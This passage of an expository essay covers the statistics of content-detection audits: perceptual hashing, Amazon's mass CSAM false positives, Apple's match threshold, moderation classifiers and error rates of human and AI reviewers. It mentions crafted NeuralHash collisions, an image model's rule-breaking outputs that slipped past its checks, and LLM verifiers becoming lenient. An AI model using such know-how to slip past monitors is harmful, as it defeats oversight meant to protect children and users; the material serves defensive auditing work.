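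An auditor can then mark the plausible range of horizontal positions and see which line is lowest there. Suppose the auditor is sure that fewer than one output in 10,000 is a copy and that a miss is less than 100 times as bad as a false flag. The horizontal position is below 0.01, so the strict threshold is better whatever the exact figures are. If copies might be as common as one in 1,000, the position could be as high as 0.09. The lines cross within that range, so the auditor needs better information to choose a threshold.

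Drummond and Holte found that researchers can easily overlook the comparison with trivial rules, which put every item in the same class. They approximately reproduced part of a published experiment that had tested classifiers at cost ratios of 1, 2, 5 and 10. One set of classifiers beat the trivial rules only between 0.28 and 0.75 on the cost curve's horizontal axis, and the ratios of 5 and 10 fell outside that range. Cost curves show only relative costs, so an auditor still needs actual amounts to decide whether an audit is worth its budget.

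Medical researchers more often use decision curves, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). The horizontal axis is the threshold probability, meaning the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor would act. The vertical axis is the net benefit:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − false positive rate × (1 − prevalence) × odds at the threshold probability.

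Vickers and colleagues compare net benefit to the profit of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars. The odds at the threshold probability are the exchange rate between false positives and true positives. In their example, a doctor would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. The doctor's threshold probability is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so the doctor considers missing a cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

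This gives auditors a practical way to state a cost ratio, because reviewers can say how many flags they would read to find one copy more easily than they can put a price on a miss. Here is the net benefit of the two thresholds for different answers, per million outputs:

| Flags worth reading to find one copy | Threshold probability | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | −160 | 589 |
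| 50 | 2% | 746 | 598 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 900 | 599 |

Net benefit is measured in copies caught, so 746 means the audit is as good as one that catches 746 copies with no false flags. Not auditing has a net benefit of zero, and the loose threshold falls below zero in the top row.

Vickers and colleagues recommend the test with the highest net benefit across the whole range of reasonable threshold probabilities. In their prostate example, they stop the graph at 20% because they think it unreasonable to require a higher risk before a biopsy. They answer the objection that nobody knows the right threshold probability by arguing that someone who cannot say whether a 40% risk is high or low cannot use the prediction anyway. I find that convincing for a single decision-maker, who has to act somehow.

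Another option is to average the expected cost over a range of cost ratios. Flores and colleagues favour the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, because it equals this average. But it gives half its weight to cases where a false flag is worse than a miss and only 1% to cost ratios above 99, so an auditor who thinks the ratio is between 50 and 500 would learn almost nothing from it. Flores and colleagues also propose versions limited to a plausible range of ratios, which would suit an audit better.

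### Caps and review capacity

Many auditors avoid weighing error costs by capping the false positive rate, at 1% for example, and choosing the most sensitive threshold that stays within the cap. The LiCoEval rule works like a very strict cap, since it flagged none of the unseen functions and assigned no cost to the copies it missed. A cap is easy to explain, and the auditor can check it on innocent outputs alone, without knowing the base rate.

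The main objection to a cap is that it implicitly sets a cost ratio between misses and false flags. In the bell-curve example, a 1% cap puts the threshold at 2.33, where the likelihood ratio is about 14. That threshold minimizes expected cost if a miss is as bad as 7 false flags at a prevalence of 1%, 70 at 0.1%, or 700 at 0.01%. An auditor who keeps the same cap while copies become rarer is acting as if each miss had become worse.

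Defenders of caps can reply that a cap is meant to protect innocent people, not to estimate costs, and that no benefit justifies some harms to them. Where a flag leads to punishment, this is a good reason to limit the number of false accusations, or each person's chance of facing one, but not the false positive rate. A 1% cap on that rate allows 9,990 false accusations in a million outputs and ten times as many in ten million. It also allows both the loose and the strict threshold, and an auditor who wants the most sensitivity would choose the loose one. An auditor who uses a cap for convenience could publish the cost ratio it implies at a few plausible base rates.

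Some auditors set the threshold by how many flags their staff can review. If reviewers can read 1,000 flags a month, the auditor sends them the 1,000 highest-scoring outputs. *From Incremental Validity to Decision Utility* (2026) discusses a similar limit in schools, where a programme may have a fixed number of places. In the example above, the loose threshold raises 10,940 flags, more than these reviewers could read, and a random 1,000 of them would contain about 87 copies. The strict threshold raises 700 flags, of which 600 are copies.

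If a new model recites twice as much but reviewers can still read only 1,000 flags, more copies go unread. The share of copies among the lowest-scoring flags they read indicates whether to hire more reviewers. If one in five of those flags is a copy, extra review is worthwhile as long as a miss costs more than four false flags.

### Costs that fall on different people

A more basic objection is that nobody can add these costs up, because different people bear them. The doctor in the prostate example advises one patient, who risks both an unnecessary biopsy and a missed cancer. In an audit, a miss harms a songwriter, while a false flag harms a student or programmer. Songwriters who lose nothing from false flags would want the auditor to flag everything, while users who will never face a lawsuit would want no flags. A developer who has to pay damages but doesn't have to compensate users for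 wasted time will probably set the threshold too low.

Flores and colleagues describe two kinds of disagreement about costs. People have different opinions about how to weigh a wrongful year in jail against letting a shoplifter go. Patients with prostate cancer differ over how much they mind the side effects of treatment, and each can be right about their own case. Averaging over such a range of costs is a reasonable way to summarise a classifier's performance, but it doesn't settle whose costs should count for more.

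The objection is strong against a single total in dollars but weaker against the rest of the method. Any threshold trades misses for false flags, even one chosen without thought, and the break-even ratio shows how many extra false flags the auditor accepts for each miss avoided. An auditor can report 50 misses and 9,990 false flags separately and let the people affected argue about how to weigh them. They will not always need to agree. If the songwriters think a miss is as bad as 200 false flags and the users think it is as bad as 40, the loose threshold is better by both measures.

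Stating the weights also lets other people check them. Xu and colleagues stated theirs when they combined three results into one score for each model. They gave a weight of 4 to naming copyleft licences correctly, because of the legal risk, 2 to naming permissive licences correctly, and 1 to avoiding strikingly similar code. But no model had more than six copyleft matches, so the most heavily weighted part of the score depends on very few functions, and a model with no copyleft matches got full marks for it. Llama 3 8B scored 0.714 even though it produced only one match and got its licence wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named 71% of the permissive licences and two of the five copyleft ones correctly, and scored 0.571.

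An auditor can also reduce the conflict by changing what a flag does. If a flag only sends an output to a reviewer, a false flag takes about five minutes of the reviewer's time, so a low threshold is easy to defend. Wrongly blocking an output or accusing its user does much more harm, so the auditor should require much stronger evidence before doing either.

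## Matching against lists of disallowed material

Some audits look for material that nobody is allowed to have, whoever made it. The best-known lists cover child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Possessing such images is a crime in most countries, so a company can't keep a collection of them to compare its files with. Instead, child safety organisations hold the images and give companies lists of hashes. The main such organisation in the United States is the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which also runs the CyberTipline, where companies report what they find.

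### Perceptual hashing

An ordinary hash no longer matches once someone resizes or resaves a picture, so the lists rely on perceptual hashes, which describe what the picture looks like. Facebook's PDQ, whose steps an open implementation on pkg.go.dev documents, works like this:

1. The software shrinks the image, converts it to shades of grey, and blurs it down to 64 by 64 pixels.
2. It breaks the result into patterns of light and dark, from coarse to fine, and keeps the 256 coarsest.
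3. It writes a 1 for each pattern that is stronger than the median and a 0 for each of the others.

Resizing or compressing a picture mostly changes fine detail, so few of the 256 bits in its code change. To compare two pictures, the software counts the bits that differ between their codes, a number called the Hamming distance. Under PDQ's recommended threshold, two pictures match if their codes differ in 31 bits or fewer.

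The codes of unrelated images should match only by chance, like two series of coin tosses, and so differ in about half their bits. McKeown and Buchanan (2023) checked this in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques* by comparing each of a million Flickr photos with 50 others chosen at random. PDQ codes differed in 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of about 8, so the threshold of 31 is about 12 standard deviations below the average. The closest pair differed in only 10 bits, which chance can't explain. The two photos were probably shots of the same scene, since the researchers had removed only identical files.

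Widening the permitted distance catches more altered copies and lets in more false matches. The effect is easiest to see with a shorter code of 64 bits, the length that the popular pHash method uses. If the bits really were coin tosses, the chances would be:

| Bits that may differ | Chance that two unrelated images match | Chance that an innocent image matches something in a list of a million |
|---|---|---|
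| 5 | 1 in 2.2 trillion | 1 in 2.2 million |
| 10 | 1 in 100 million | 1% |
| 15 | 1 in 82,000 | Nearly 100% |

Widening the distance allowed for a match by ten bits turns a nearly perfect detector into one that flags everything. But a narrow distance can miss pictures that people have altered. McKeown and Buchanan review earlier tests in which compression barely affected perceptual hashes, while mirroring, rotating and cropping changed them much more. They also describe an experiment in which any distance wide enough to catch the researchers' altered images would have produced too many false matches.

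Some methods also produce false matches at a distance of zero. One, which uses only an image's colours, gave more than 60,000 of the million photos one of just three codes. Another gave the same code to 5,527 photos. If a listed image had one of these codes, thousands of innocent photos would match it exactly, and no threshold could separate them from it.

### Amazon's million reports

In 2025 Amazon scanned billions of items from the public web for known CSAM before using them to train its AI models. The scan flagged 1,098,047 items. Amazon removed all of them from the training data and reported them to the CyberTipline. People reviewed the matches only afterwards and found that 4,376 (0.40%) were real, according to a letter from Amazon (2026) to Senator Charles Grassley. Amazon then withdrew the other 1,093,671 reports.

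Amazon says only that it scanned "billions" of items. The false positive rate was about 0.11% if it scanned one billion and about 0.02% if it scanned five billion. The scan correctly passed at least 99.89% of innocent items, but about 250 of every 251 flags were wrong. For most flags to be right, the false positive rate would have had to be about 250 times lower. The factor of 250 doesn't depend on how many items Amazon scanned, because it is the number of false flags divided by the number of true ones.

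Although this was training data, the same arithmetic applies to scans of model outputs, where true cases may be even rarer. Amazon says it knows of no instance of its models generating CSAM, and a generated image would match a list of known images only if the model had reproduced one of them.

Amazon said it wanted to avoid missing anything. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We intentionally use an over-inclusive threshold for scanning." The spokesperson added that this produced many false positives. By the cost rule, acting on a flag with a 0.40% chance of being right makes sense if a miss is at least 250 times as bad as a false flag. Many people would accept that ratio for images of child abuse.

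But the harm from a false flag depends on what happens next, and Amazon both removed each flagged item from its training data and reported it to NCMEC. Removing an innocent item does almost no harm, and the scan removed at most 0.11% of the data, so a very loose threshold is easy to defend for removal. Reporting an innocent item is different because the burden falls on someone other than Amazon.

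Amazon's AI unit filed 30,759 reports in 2024, or about 84 a day. In the first half of 2025 it filed about 380,000, or more than 2,000 a day. NCMEC told the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn that the reports included neither the matching file nor its hash (*Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*). NCMEC therefore could not check them. It told her in January 2026 that it had heard about the false positives only the week before.

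In its defence, Amazon said it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that these reports would lack the details needed to act on them, and had set up a separate channel so that they would not dilute its other reports, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. NCMEC told Grassley that in 2025 law enforcement could act on none of them, according to The Washington Times (2026). The newspaper notes that false positives make investigators waste time on bogus leads. These reports contained no leads to follow, so the larger harm may have been to the true cases. Until Amazon reviewed its matches, the 4,376 real images were as useless to investigators as the million false ones. Amazon has since given NCMEC the web addresses of the real images where it had them.

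### A misread statistic

The reports also misled the public. Amazon ticked the "Generative AI" checkbox on the CyberTipline form because it had found the items while preparing data for AI models. In July 2025 The New York Times ran a headline that AI-generated abuse images were flooding the internet, and reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon had filed 380,000 (78%) of the 485,000 reports, and none of Amazon's involved an AI-generated image.

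The newspaper corrected the story a day later to say that the count included attempts to create material. According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, this was still wrong because the count actually came from matches to known images in training data. The mistaken reading lasted until Bloomberg's investigation in January 2026, and a press release for a Senate bill repeated it.

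Most of the matches behind this statistic were false, and even the true ones met a different target condition from the one readers had in mind. Removing the false matches would still have left thousands of real images that no AI had made.

NCMEC counted 1.5 million AI-related reports in 2025, of which Amazon filed 1.1 million. Among the rest, NCMEC lists more than 7,000 reports of users generating or possessing AI-made abuse images and more than 12,000 reports of abuse images in other companies' training data. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (November 2026) gives a total that matches the count without Amazon's reports, so anyone comparing years has to check which total a writer has used.

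### What Amazon changed

Amazon now has people confirm matches from the public web before it reports them, and its reports include the file, its name and its source address, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Amazon has also added filters to the scan, which it says substantially reduce the false positive rate, but it gives no new figure.

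Human review is probably the more important change. Even if the filters cut false positives to a tenth and lost no true matches, about 96% of flags would still be wrong. But checking 1,098,047 matches at ten seconds each takes about 3,050 hours, and reviewers have to look at the real images too. A better filter reduces that burden, even if most flags are still wrong.

Amazon already worked this way in its photo storage service, Amazon Photos. The service checks uploads against hashes using software from Thorn, a child safety nonprofit, and people verify the matches. In 2025 the service reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts.

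### Apple's many-match threshold

Apple planned a different protection against false matches, a minimum number of matches per account. In its 2021 design for iCloud Photos, a user's device would use a perceptual hash called NeuralHash to compare each photo with a list of known CSAM as it uploaded the photo. Apple would learn nothing about any match until the account had about 30. Its staff could then view low-resolution copies of the matching photos, and would report the account only after confirming that the photos showed CSAM.

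Apple (2021) tested NeuralHash on 100 million photos that were not CSAM and got three false matches. To be cautious, the company assumed a false-match rate of one in a million per photo, more than 30 times higher. It set the threshold for flagging an account at 30 matches to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion.

The calculation uses the binomial distribution. If an account holds *n* innocent photos and each has a probability *p* of a false match, the chance of exactly *k* false matches is

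C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* photos out of *n*. The chance of wrongly flagging the account is the sum of these terms from the required number of matches upwards. Suppose someone has 100,000 innocent photos and the false match rate is one in a million. The expected number of false matches is 0.1, and the chances are:

| Matches required | Chance of wrongly flagging the account |
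|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 0.47% |
| 3 | 0.015% |
| 5 | 1 in 13 million |
| 8 | 1 in 4.4 trillion |

Each extra match makes an innocent explanation much less likely, because all the false matches would have to occur in one account. A threshold of eight matches would meet Apple's target for this user. Larger libraries need a higher threshold, and Apple assumed a library bigger than any that existed. By the same formula, a threshold of 30 matches keeps the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion for libraries of up to about 5.7 million photos.

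This protection also causes misses. Someone with 20 known abuse images would never reach the threshold of 30, however well NeuralHash worked. The Amazon Photos figures suggest how common such cases might be. If 3,069 accounts held 21,437 reported images, with at least one in each, then at most 633 accounts could have had 30 or more. A rule like Apple's would have missed at least 79% of the accounts that Amazon reported.

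The arithmetic also depends on false matches being independent. A person who takes 30 nearly identical photos of one scene breaks that assumption, since a perceptual hash is designed to give similar pictures similar codes. An attacker could also break it by sending a victim a batch of images made to cause false matches. McKeown and Buchanan cite work showing that people can deliberately create images whose NeuralHash codes collide with those of other images. Apple's safeguard against such an attack was human review.

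An error in the list would also defeat the threshold, because an innocent image on the list matches its own copies perfectly. Apple proposed to use only hashes submitted independently by at least two child safety organisations under different governments.

Open Privacy's *Revisiting First Impressions* argues that Apple's test of 100 million photos is a small sample for a service that might receive billions a day, and that the result depends on the size of the list and the kind of photos, neither of which Apple had disclosed. The second objection has some merit. Apple also tested about 500,000 pornographic images, which might resemble the listed ones more closely, and found no false matches. By the rule of three, the true rate for such images could still be as high as six in a million, which is above Apple's supposed worst case. But the threshold of 30 matches is high enough that this hardly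 matters for any realistic library. Even at that rate, an account with a million such images would have only about a 1 in 400 billion chance of reaching 30 false matches.

Apple paused its plan to scan for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in 2021 after widespread criticism and dropped it in December 2022. According to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023), it did so partly because it feared that scanning would give data thieves new ways in and could lead to bulk surveillance.

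Counting matches works for judging an account, a user or a long document, because innocent ones should have almost no matches. It doesn't work for Amazon's problem, where each web item had to be judged on its own. It also doesn't work for judging a whole model with a fixed threshold, because a model that produces enough innocent outputs will eventually exceed 30 false matches, however low the false positive rate.

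### Text and new images

Lists of hashes contain only images that someone has already identified. For text, and for images nobody has seen before, developers need other methods.

A developer can use the same scores that find copied text to compare an output with known disallowed examples, such as instructions for making a weapon. Embeddings can catch a paraphrased example, but they also tend to give high scores to news reports and safety warnings on the same subject. The target condition here is usually what a text would help someone do, which can differ greatly between two texts about the same chemical even when they are close in meaning.

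The alternative is a classifier trained on labelled examples to score how likely a text or image is to break a rule. It doesn't match outputs against a list, so its false positive rate doesn't rise as a list grows. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes one that accepts text and images and returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm, plus an overall flag. Developers can use the scores to set a different threshold for each category. But each added category can produce more false flags, so ten categories that each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless outputs can together flag up to 1%.

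Some newer classifiers take the rule as an input. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends its models for classifying content against a policy the developer supplies. The developer can therefore easily change the target condition, but error rates measured for one policy are weak evidence of the error rates for another.

When a classifier blocks outputs automatically, its false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the product refuses. At a rate of 0.1%, a hypothetical service that handles 100 million harmless requests a day would wrongly refuse 100,000 of them. Reviewers don't see these errors unless users complain, so developers have to look for them.

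OpenAI uses both approaches for images. It matches uploads against hashes of known CSAM and runs a classifier to find new material. In November 2026 it released a new classifier for vetted organisations. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate, based on images uploaded by users, that the new classifier would raise 48% fewer flags than its existing tool and find about as many abusive images. Finding the same number of cases with 52% of the flags makes each flag about 1.9 times as likely to be right, which agrees with OpenAI's statement that precision roughly doubled. We can't work out the precision of either tool from these figures.

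Results from early users are hard to compare. At fal, a company that hosts AI models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. The first figure covers only the highest scores, and the second counts bans rather than abusive images. The two companies' users may also upload such material at different rates, which would change the precision even with identical thresholds.

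OpenAI also published the classifier's sensitivity by children's race, which is unusual in this field. According to *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026), the classifier caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. If the test images are representative, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the gap and suspect that other classifiers have similar ones that have not been disclosed.

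A single sensitivity figure, or a single threshold chosen to suit the average, would have hidden this difference. Lowering the threshold for everyone would catch more of the missed images but raise more false flags in every group. Better training data could reduce the misses without adding false flags, though OpenAI depends on other organisations for its data.

The final number of harmful outputs depends on the model as well as on the classifier that checks it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* gives results for an image generator on prompts written to elicit images that break its rules:

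| Mode | Attempts | Images that broke the rules | Caught by the checks | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,112 | 685 (22.0%) | 658 (96.1%) | 27 |
| Thinking | 6,944 | 464 (6.7%) | 406 (87.5%) | 58 |

The checks were clearly less sensitive in thinking mode, where the model reasons before it draws. But the model also produced far fewer forbidden images in that mode, so the share of attempts in which one got through was almost the same, 0.87% in standard mode and 0.84% in thinking mode. An auditor who compared only the sensitivities would have judged thinking mode more dangerous. OpenAI cautions that these prompts don't reflect what users ordinarily ask for, so neither 22.0% nor 6.7% estimates how often the model produces forbidden images in real use.

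## Checking the flags and sampling what was not flagged

Amazon's reviewers now check each match before the company reports it, so they act as a second test on whatever the scan flagged. In medicine, this is called testing in series. A cheap test goes first, and it should be sensitive because a case it misses never reaches the later tests. Only people who test positive then get a more specific test, which may be slower or more expensive.

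### HIV testing as a model

The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends such a series for diagnosing HIV. Each test must have a sensitivity of at least 99% and a specificity of at least 98%, and the whole series must have a positive predictive value of at least 99%. Before 2019, WHO advised countries where more than 5% of people had HIV to require two positive results in a row for a diagnosis, and other countries to require three. It now recommends three everywhere because, as *Preventing HIV misdiagnosis* (2023) explains, fewer than 5% of the people tested in most testing services have the virus. WHO kept this recommendation in its 2024 guidelines.

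A modelling study gives the expected results for 100,000 people tested:

| Share of people tested who have HIV | False diagnoses with two tests | Positive predictive value | False diagnoses with three tests | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43 | 99.6% | 0.86 | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 45 | 99.1% | 0.91 | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 47 | 95.4% | 0.95 | 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 48 | 91.2% | 0.95 | 99.8% |

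Two tests produce about 45 false diagnoses in every row, because at least 90% of the people tested are uninfected. For those 45 to make up no more than 1% of all diagnoses, there must be at least about 4,500 true ones, a prevalence of about 4.5%. This is close to the 5% line, which dates to 1997 according to *Treatment-adjusted prevalence to assess HIV testing programmes*.

At 1% prevalence, only about 1,000 of the 100,000 people get as far as the third test, so it adds less than half a percent to the total cost. It also raises the number of missed infections from 10 to 12.

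### Two detectors in series

Suppose an auditor runs two detectors in series on a million outputs, 100 of them copied. Each detector catches 95% of copies and wrongly flags 1% of innocent outputs. The first flags 95 copies and 9,999 innocent outputs, so fewer than 1% of its flags are true. If the detectors' errors are unrelated, the second also flags about 90 of those copies and 100 of those innocent outputs, so about 47% of the remaining flags are true.

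The result is much worse if the second detector tends to make the same mistakes. The table shows what happens as it passes more of the first detector's false flags, with five minutes of review per remaining flag:

| Share of false flags that the second detector passes | False flags left | Share of flags that are true | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 100 | 47% | 16 hours |
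| 5% | 500 | 15% | 49 hours |
| 20% | 2,000 | 4% | 174 hours |
| 50% | 5,000 | 2% | 424 hours |

The second detector's published false positive rate could be 1% in every row. If it were run on all 999,900 innocent outputs, it would flag 9,999 of them. The rows differ only in how many of those the first detector had also flagged. To find out which row applies, the auditor has to test the second detector on the first one's false flags.

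Two detectors tend to make the same errors when both measure the same overlap. A second overlap measure would probably also have flagged most of the 144 matches that Ziegler sorted by hand as innocent in GitHub's Copilot study, because the words did match. A better second stage uses a different kind of evidence, such as how many unrelated documents contain the passage or whether the user's prompt supplied the text.

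HIV tests have the same problem. *Designing HIV Testing Algorithms Based on 2015 WHO Guidelines* simulated series of tests using real results from six African sites. On samples from Conakry, Guinea, one combination had a positive predictive value of only 98.3%, apparently because two of its tests tended to give false positives on the same samples.

WHO therefore tells countries to measure shared false reactions before they choose a combination. Awoh, Takou and colleagues (2026) did this in Cameroon for *Verification of False Reactivity in HIV Rapid Diagnostic Tests*, running eight approved tests on 100 uninfected samples. Four of the tests gave no false positives, and the others gave one, one, two and four. One sample gave a false positive on two different tests. With these counts, at least one overlap would occur about one time in five even if the errors were independent, so this is only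 weak evidence that the two tests share a flaw. Measuring how often two good detectors fail together requires a large number of samples known to be negative.

WHO advises against using a third test as a tiebreaker when two tests disagree, citing a study in which a tiebreaker caused 123 of 129 false HIV diagnoses. The arithmetic for copied outputs is similar. The second detector rejects about 9,900 of the first one's false flags. A third detector with the same error rates, used to settle disagreements, would restore about 99 of them and recover four or five copies that the second had rejected. If every flag instead had to pass all three detectors, about 86 copies and one false flag would remain, assuming all the errors were independent.

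### Reviewers as detectors

The people who read the remaining flags also have a sensitivity and a false positive rate. The best evidence on human reviewers comes from American lawsuits, where each side must hand over the documents relevant to the case, called responsive documents. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) cites two studies in which reviewers found 59% and 50% of the responsive documents on average. In the first, individual results ranged from 25% to 80%.

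When checks run in series, their sensitivities multiply. If a keyword search, a ranking program and a reviewer each find 70% of what reaches them, together they find 34%. In the example with two detectors, a reviewer who recognises 70% of the flagged copies would confirm 63 of the original 100. The 70% figure may be too low for word-for-word copying, which is easier to recognise than legal relevance.

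Auditors often have two people read the same flags and report how often they agree. The figure can look good when copies are rare. Suppose two reviewers each read 1,000 flags and each mark 50 as copies, but only 25 are the same. They agree on 95% of the flags, because both rejected 925. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

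Here chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95², or 90.5%, so kappa is about 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each reviewer confirmed only half of the outputs the other had labeled as copies.

Two reviewers can also agree and both be wrong, since they can share a mistaken rule. Even an expert whose judgement serves as the reference standard makes mistakes. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* discusses a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, which compared an AI tool with a team of 24 reviewers on 45,004 documents about opioid marketing. The AI found 88% of the responsive documents and the team found 64%, measured against one expert's reading of a random sample of 1,000, of which the expert marked 73 as responsive. The researchers then showed the expert the AI's reasoning on documents the expert had rejected, and the expert changed ten verdicts. If all ten changes were right, the expert had missed 10 of 83 responsive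 documents, or 12%.

But Cameron points out that nobody checked whether the AI's reasoning was correct or only persuasive, and that the researchers never tried to argue the expert out of a "responsive" verdict. In any audit where reviewers see the detector's score or explanation, a reviewer who defers to the detector repeats its errors, which defeats the purpose of a second stage. Reviewers can reduce this problem by recording a verdict before they see the score.

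Fatigue and expectation also change a reviewer's error rates. Someone who has rejected a hundred flags in a row may start to skim. Psychologists have found that people doing visual search tasks miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, partly because they become quicker to answer "nothing there". Only one in 106 of the first detector's flags is a copy, so people reviewing them would be prone to this. Shorter shifts may help, and so may reading the flags in random order, because reviewers who read from the highest score down reach the most doubtful flags when they are most tired.

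### AI checkers

An auditor could give the flags to a language model instead. A model doesn't get tired, but its threshold can shift without anyone intending it. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, asked three open-weight models to check worked solutions to mathematics problems. Before some requests, they placed in the model's context an exchange in which the same model had audited and repaired a solution to a different problem. For comparison, they used an exchange of the same length that was unrelated to auditing.

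After the audit exchange, every model wrongly flagged fewer correct solutions under all five wordings of the request, and the drop was between 2.8 and 11.5 percentage points. The models also flagged fewer incorrect solutions, and they did not become detectably better at telling the two apart. One model's false positive rate fell from 23.2% to about 19.7%, and its sensitivity fell from 90.1% to 88.5%.

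Leniency happened to help in this test. One of the researchers read 50 false alarms from one model and judged 41 to be plain mistakes. Whether leniency would help in an audit depends on how common true cases are and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If one item in 100 is a true case, the change from 23.2% to 19.7% is worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 217 times as bad as a false alarm. If half the items are true cases, the limit is about 2.2 times.

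The evidence covers one kind of task and no leading commercial models. Mazaheri and Mazaheri also set aside two models that barely responded to changes in their instructions, and one of those became stricter after the audit exchange. Still, the precaution takes little effort. The auditor can start each check with an empty context, and can run the same known copies and known non-copies through the checker after any change to the pipeline.

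### Verification bias

An auditor who looked only at the lenient checker's flags would see its precision rise and might conclude that it had improved, because the extra misses would be among the items nobody read. Medical researchers call this distortion verification bias. In the extreme case, reviewers check only the flagged outputs, as GitHub and Amazon did. The detector has then caught every copy they know about, so its apparent sensitivity is 100%.

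Checking a few unflagged outputs doesn't remove the bias unless the auditor also adjusts the counts. Suppose a detector flags 500 of 10,000 outputs. Reviewers read all 500 flags and one-tenth of the rest:

| | All outputs | Checked | Copies found | Estimated copies in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 950 | 10 | 100 |

Reviewers found 200 copies among the flagged outputs and 10 in a one-tenth sample of the unflagged outputs. Those 10 represent about 100 copies, so the detector caught about 200 of 300, a sensitivity of 67%. Counting only the outputs that reviewers checked would overstate sensitivity, at 200 of 210, or 95%. It would also understate specificity. The detector correctly left 940 of the 1,240 checked non-copies unflagged, or 76%, compared with about 9,400 of all 9,700 non-copies, or 97%.

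Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published this correction in 1983. It takes the share of copies found in each group and weights it by the size of the whole group:

sensitivity = (share flagged × share of flags that are copies) / (share flagged × share of flags that are copies + share not flagged × share of unflagged outputs that are copies).

The correction assumes that, among outputs with the same detector result, copies are as likely to be checked as non-copies. This assumption fails if reviewers choose unflagged outputs because a songwriter complained about them, since those outputs are more likely to be copies. If the choice depended on something the auditor recorded, such as length, the auditor can make the correction separately for each length and add up the results.

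It also can't make up for a small number of cases. With ten copies in the sample of 950, the number of copies among all unflagged outputs could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 184, so sensitivity could be anywhere from 52% to 81%.

### The elusion test

Lawyers also sample what a search did not flag. They call the documents it left out the null set, and the share of those documents that are relevant the elusion. In a dispute over the price of the drug Acthar, the plaintiffs wanted the manufacturer to review a random sample of its null set, and the manufacturer objected to the expense. In its *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found the sample a reasonable check and saw no evidence that it would be too burdensome.

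The plaintiffs asked for a 95% confidence level and a 2% margin of error. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) points out that this is only a roundabout way of asking for a random sample of 2,400. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes lawyers' "odd fixation" on the nearly identical number 2,399. The number comes from the worst case, in which half of the documents are relevant. When copies are rare, a margin of two percentage points is too wide to be useful, because 2% of 990,000 unflagged outputs is 19,800.

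A sample with no copies in it gives a tighter limit, but still a loose one. If an auditor reads 3,000 unflagged outputs and finds no copies, the share of copies among the unflagged could still be as high as 0.1%, by the rule of three. Among 990,000 unflagged outputs, that is about 990 misses. An auditor with 95 true flags could then claim only that the detector's sensitivity was at least about 9%.

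In the example with 100 copies in a million outputs, the first detector misses five, and a random sample of 3,000 unflagged outputs would contain no copies 98.5% of the time. If a detector missed 95 of the 100, the sample would still contain none 75% of the time, so a clean sample barely helps distinguish the two detectors. To rule out ten or more misses with 95% confidence, the auditor would have to read about 256,000 unflagged outputs, more than a quarter of the total unflagged, and find no copies.

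Elusion tests suit lawsuits better than audits of AI outputs because relevant documents are usually much more common than copied outputs. Even in lawsuits, though, relevant documents can be scarce. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, a professional body for e-discovery specialists, explains that the alternative, a random sample of the whole collection, must then be very large to contain enough relevant documents to be useful.

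An elusion test also ignores copies that the software flagged and a reviewer wrongly dismissed. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an invented example with five million documents:

| How the review treated them | Documents | Sample | Responsive in the sample | Estimated responsive documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and marked responsive | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
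| Read and marked not responsive | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

An elusion test uses only the bottom row and assumes the reviewers were right about the rest. It gives an estimate of 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%, for the review's sensitivity. Sampling all three groups gives 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%.

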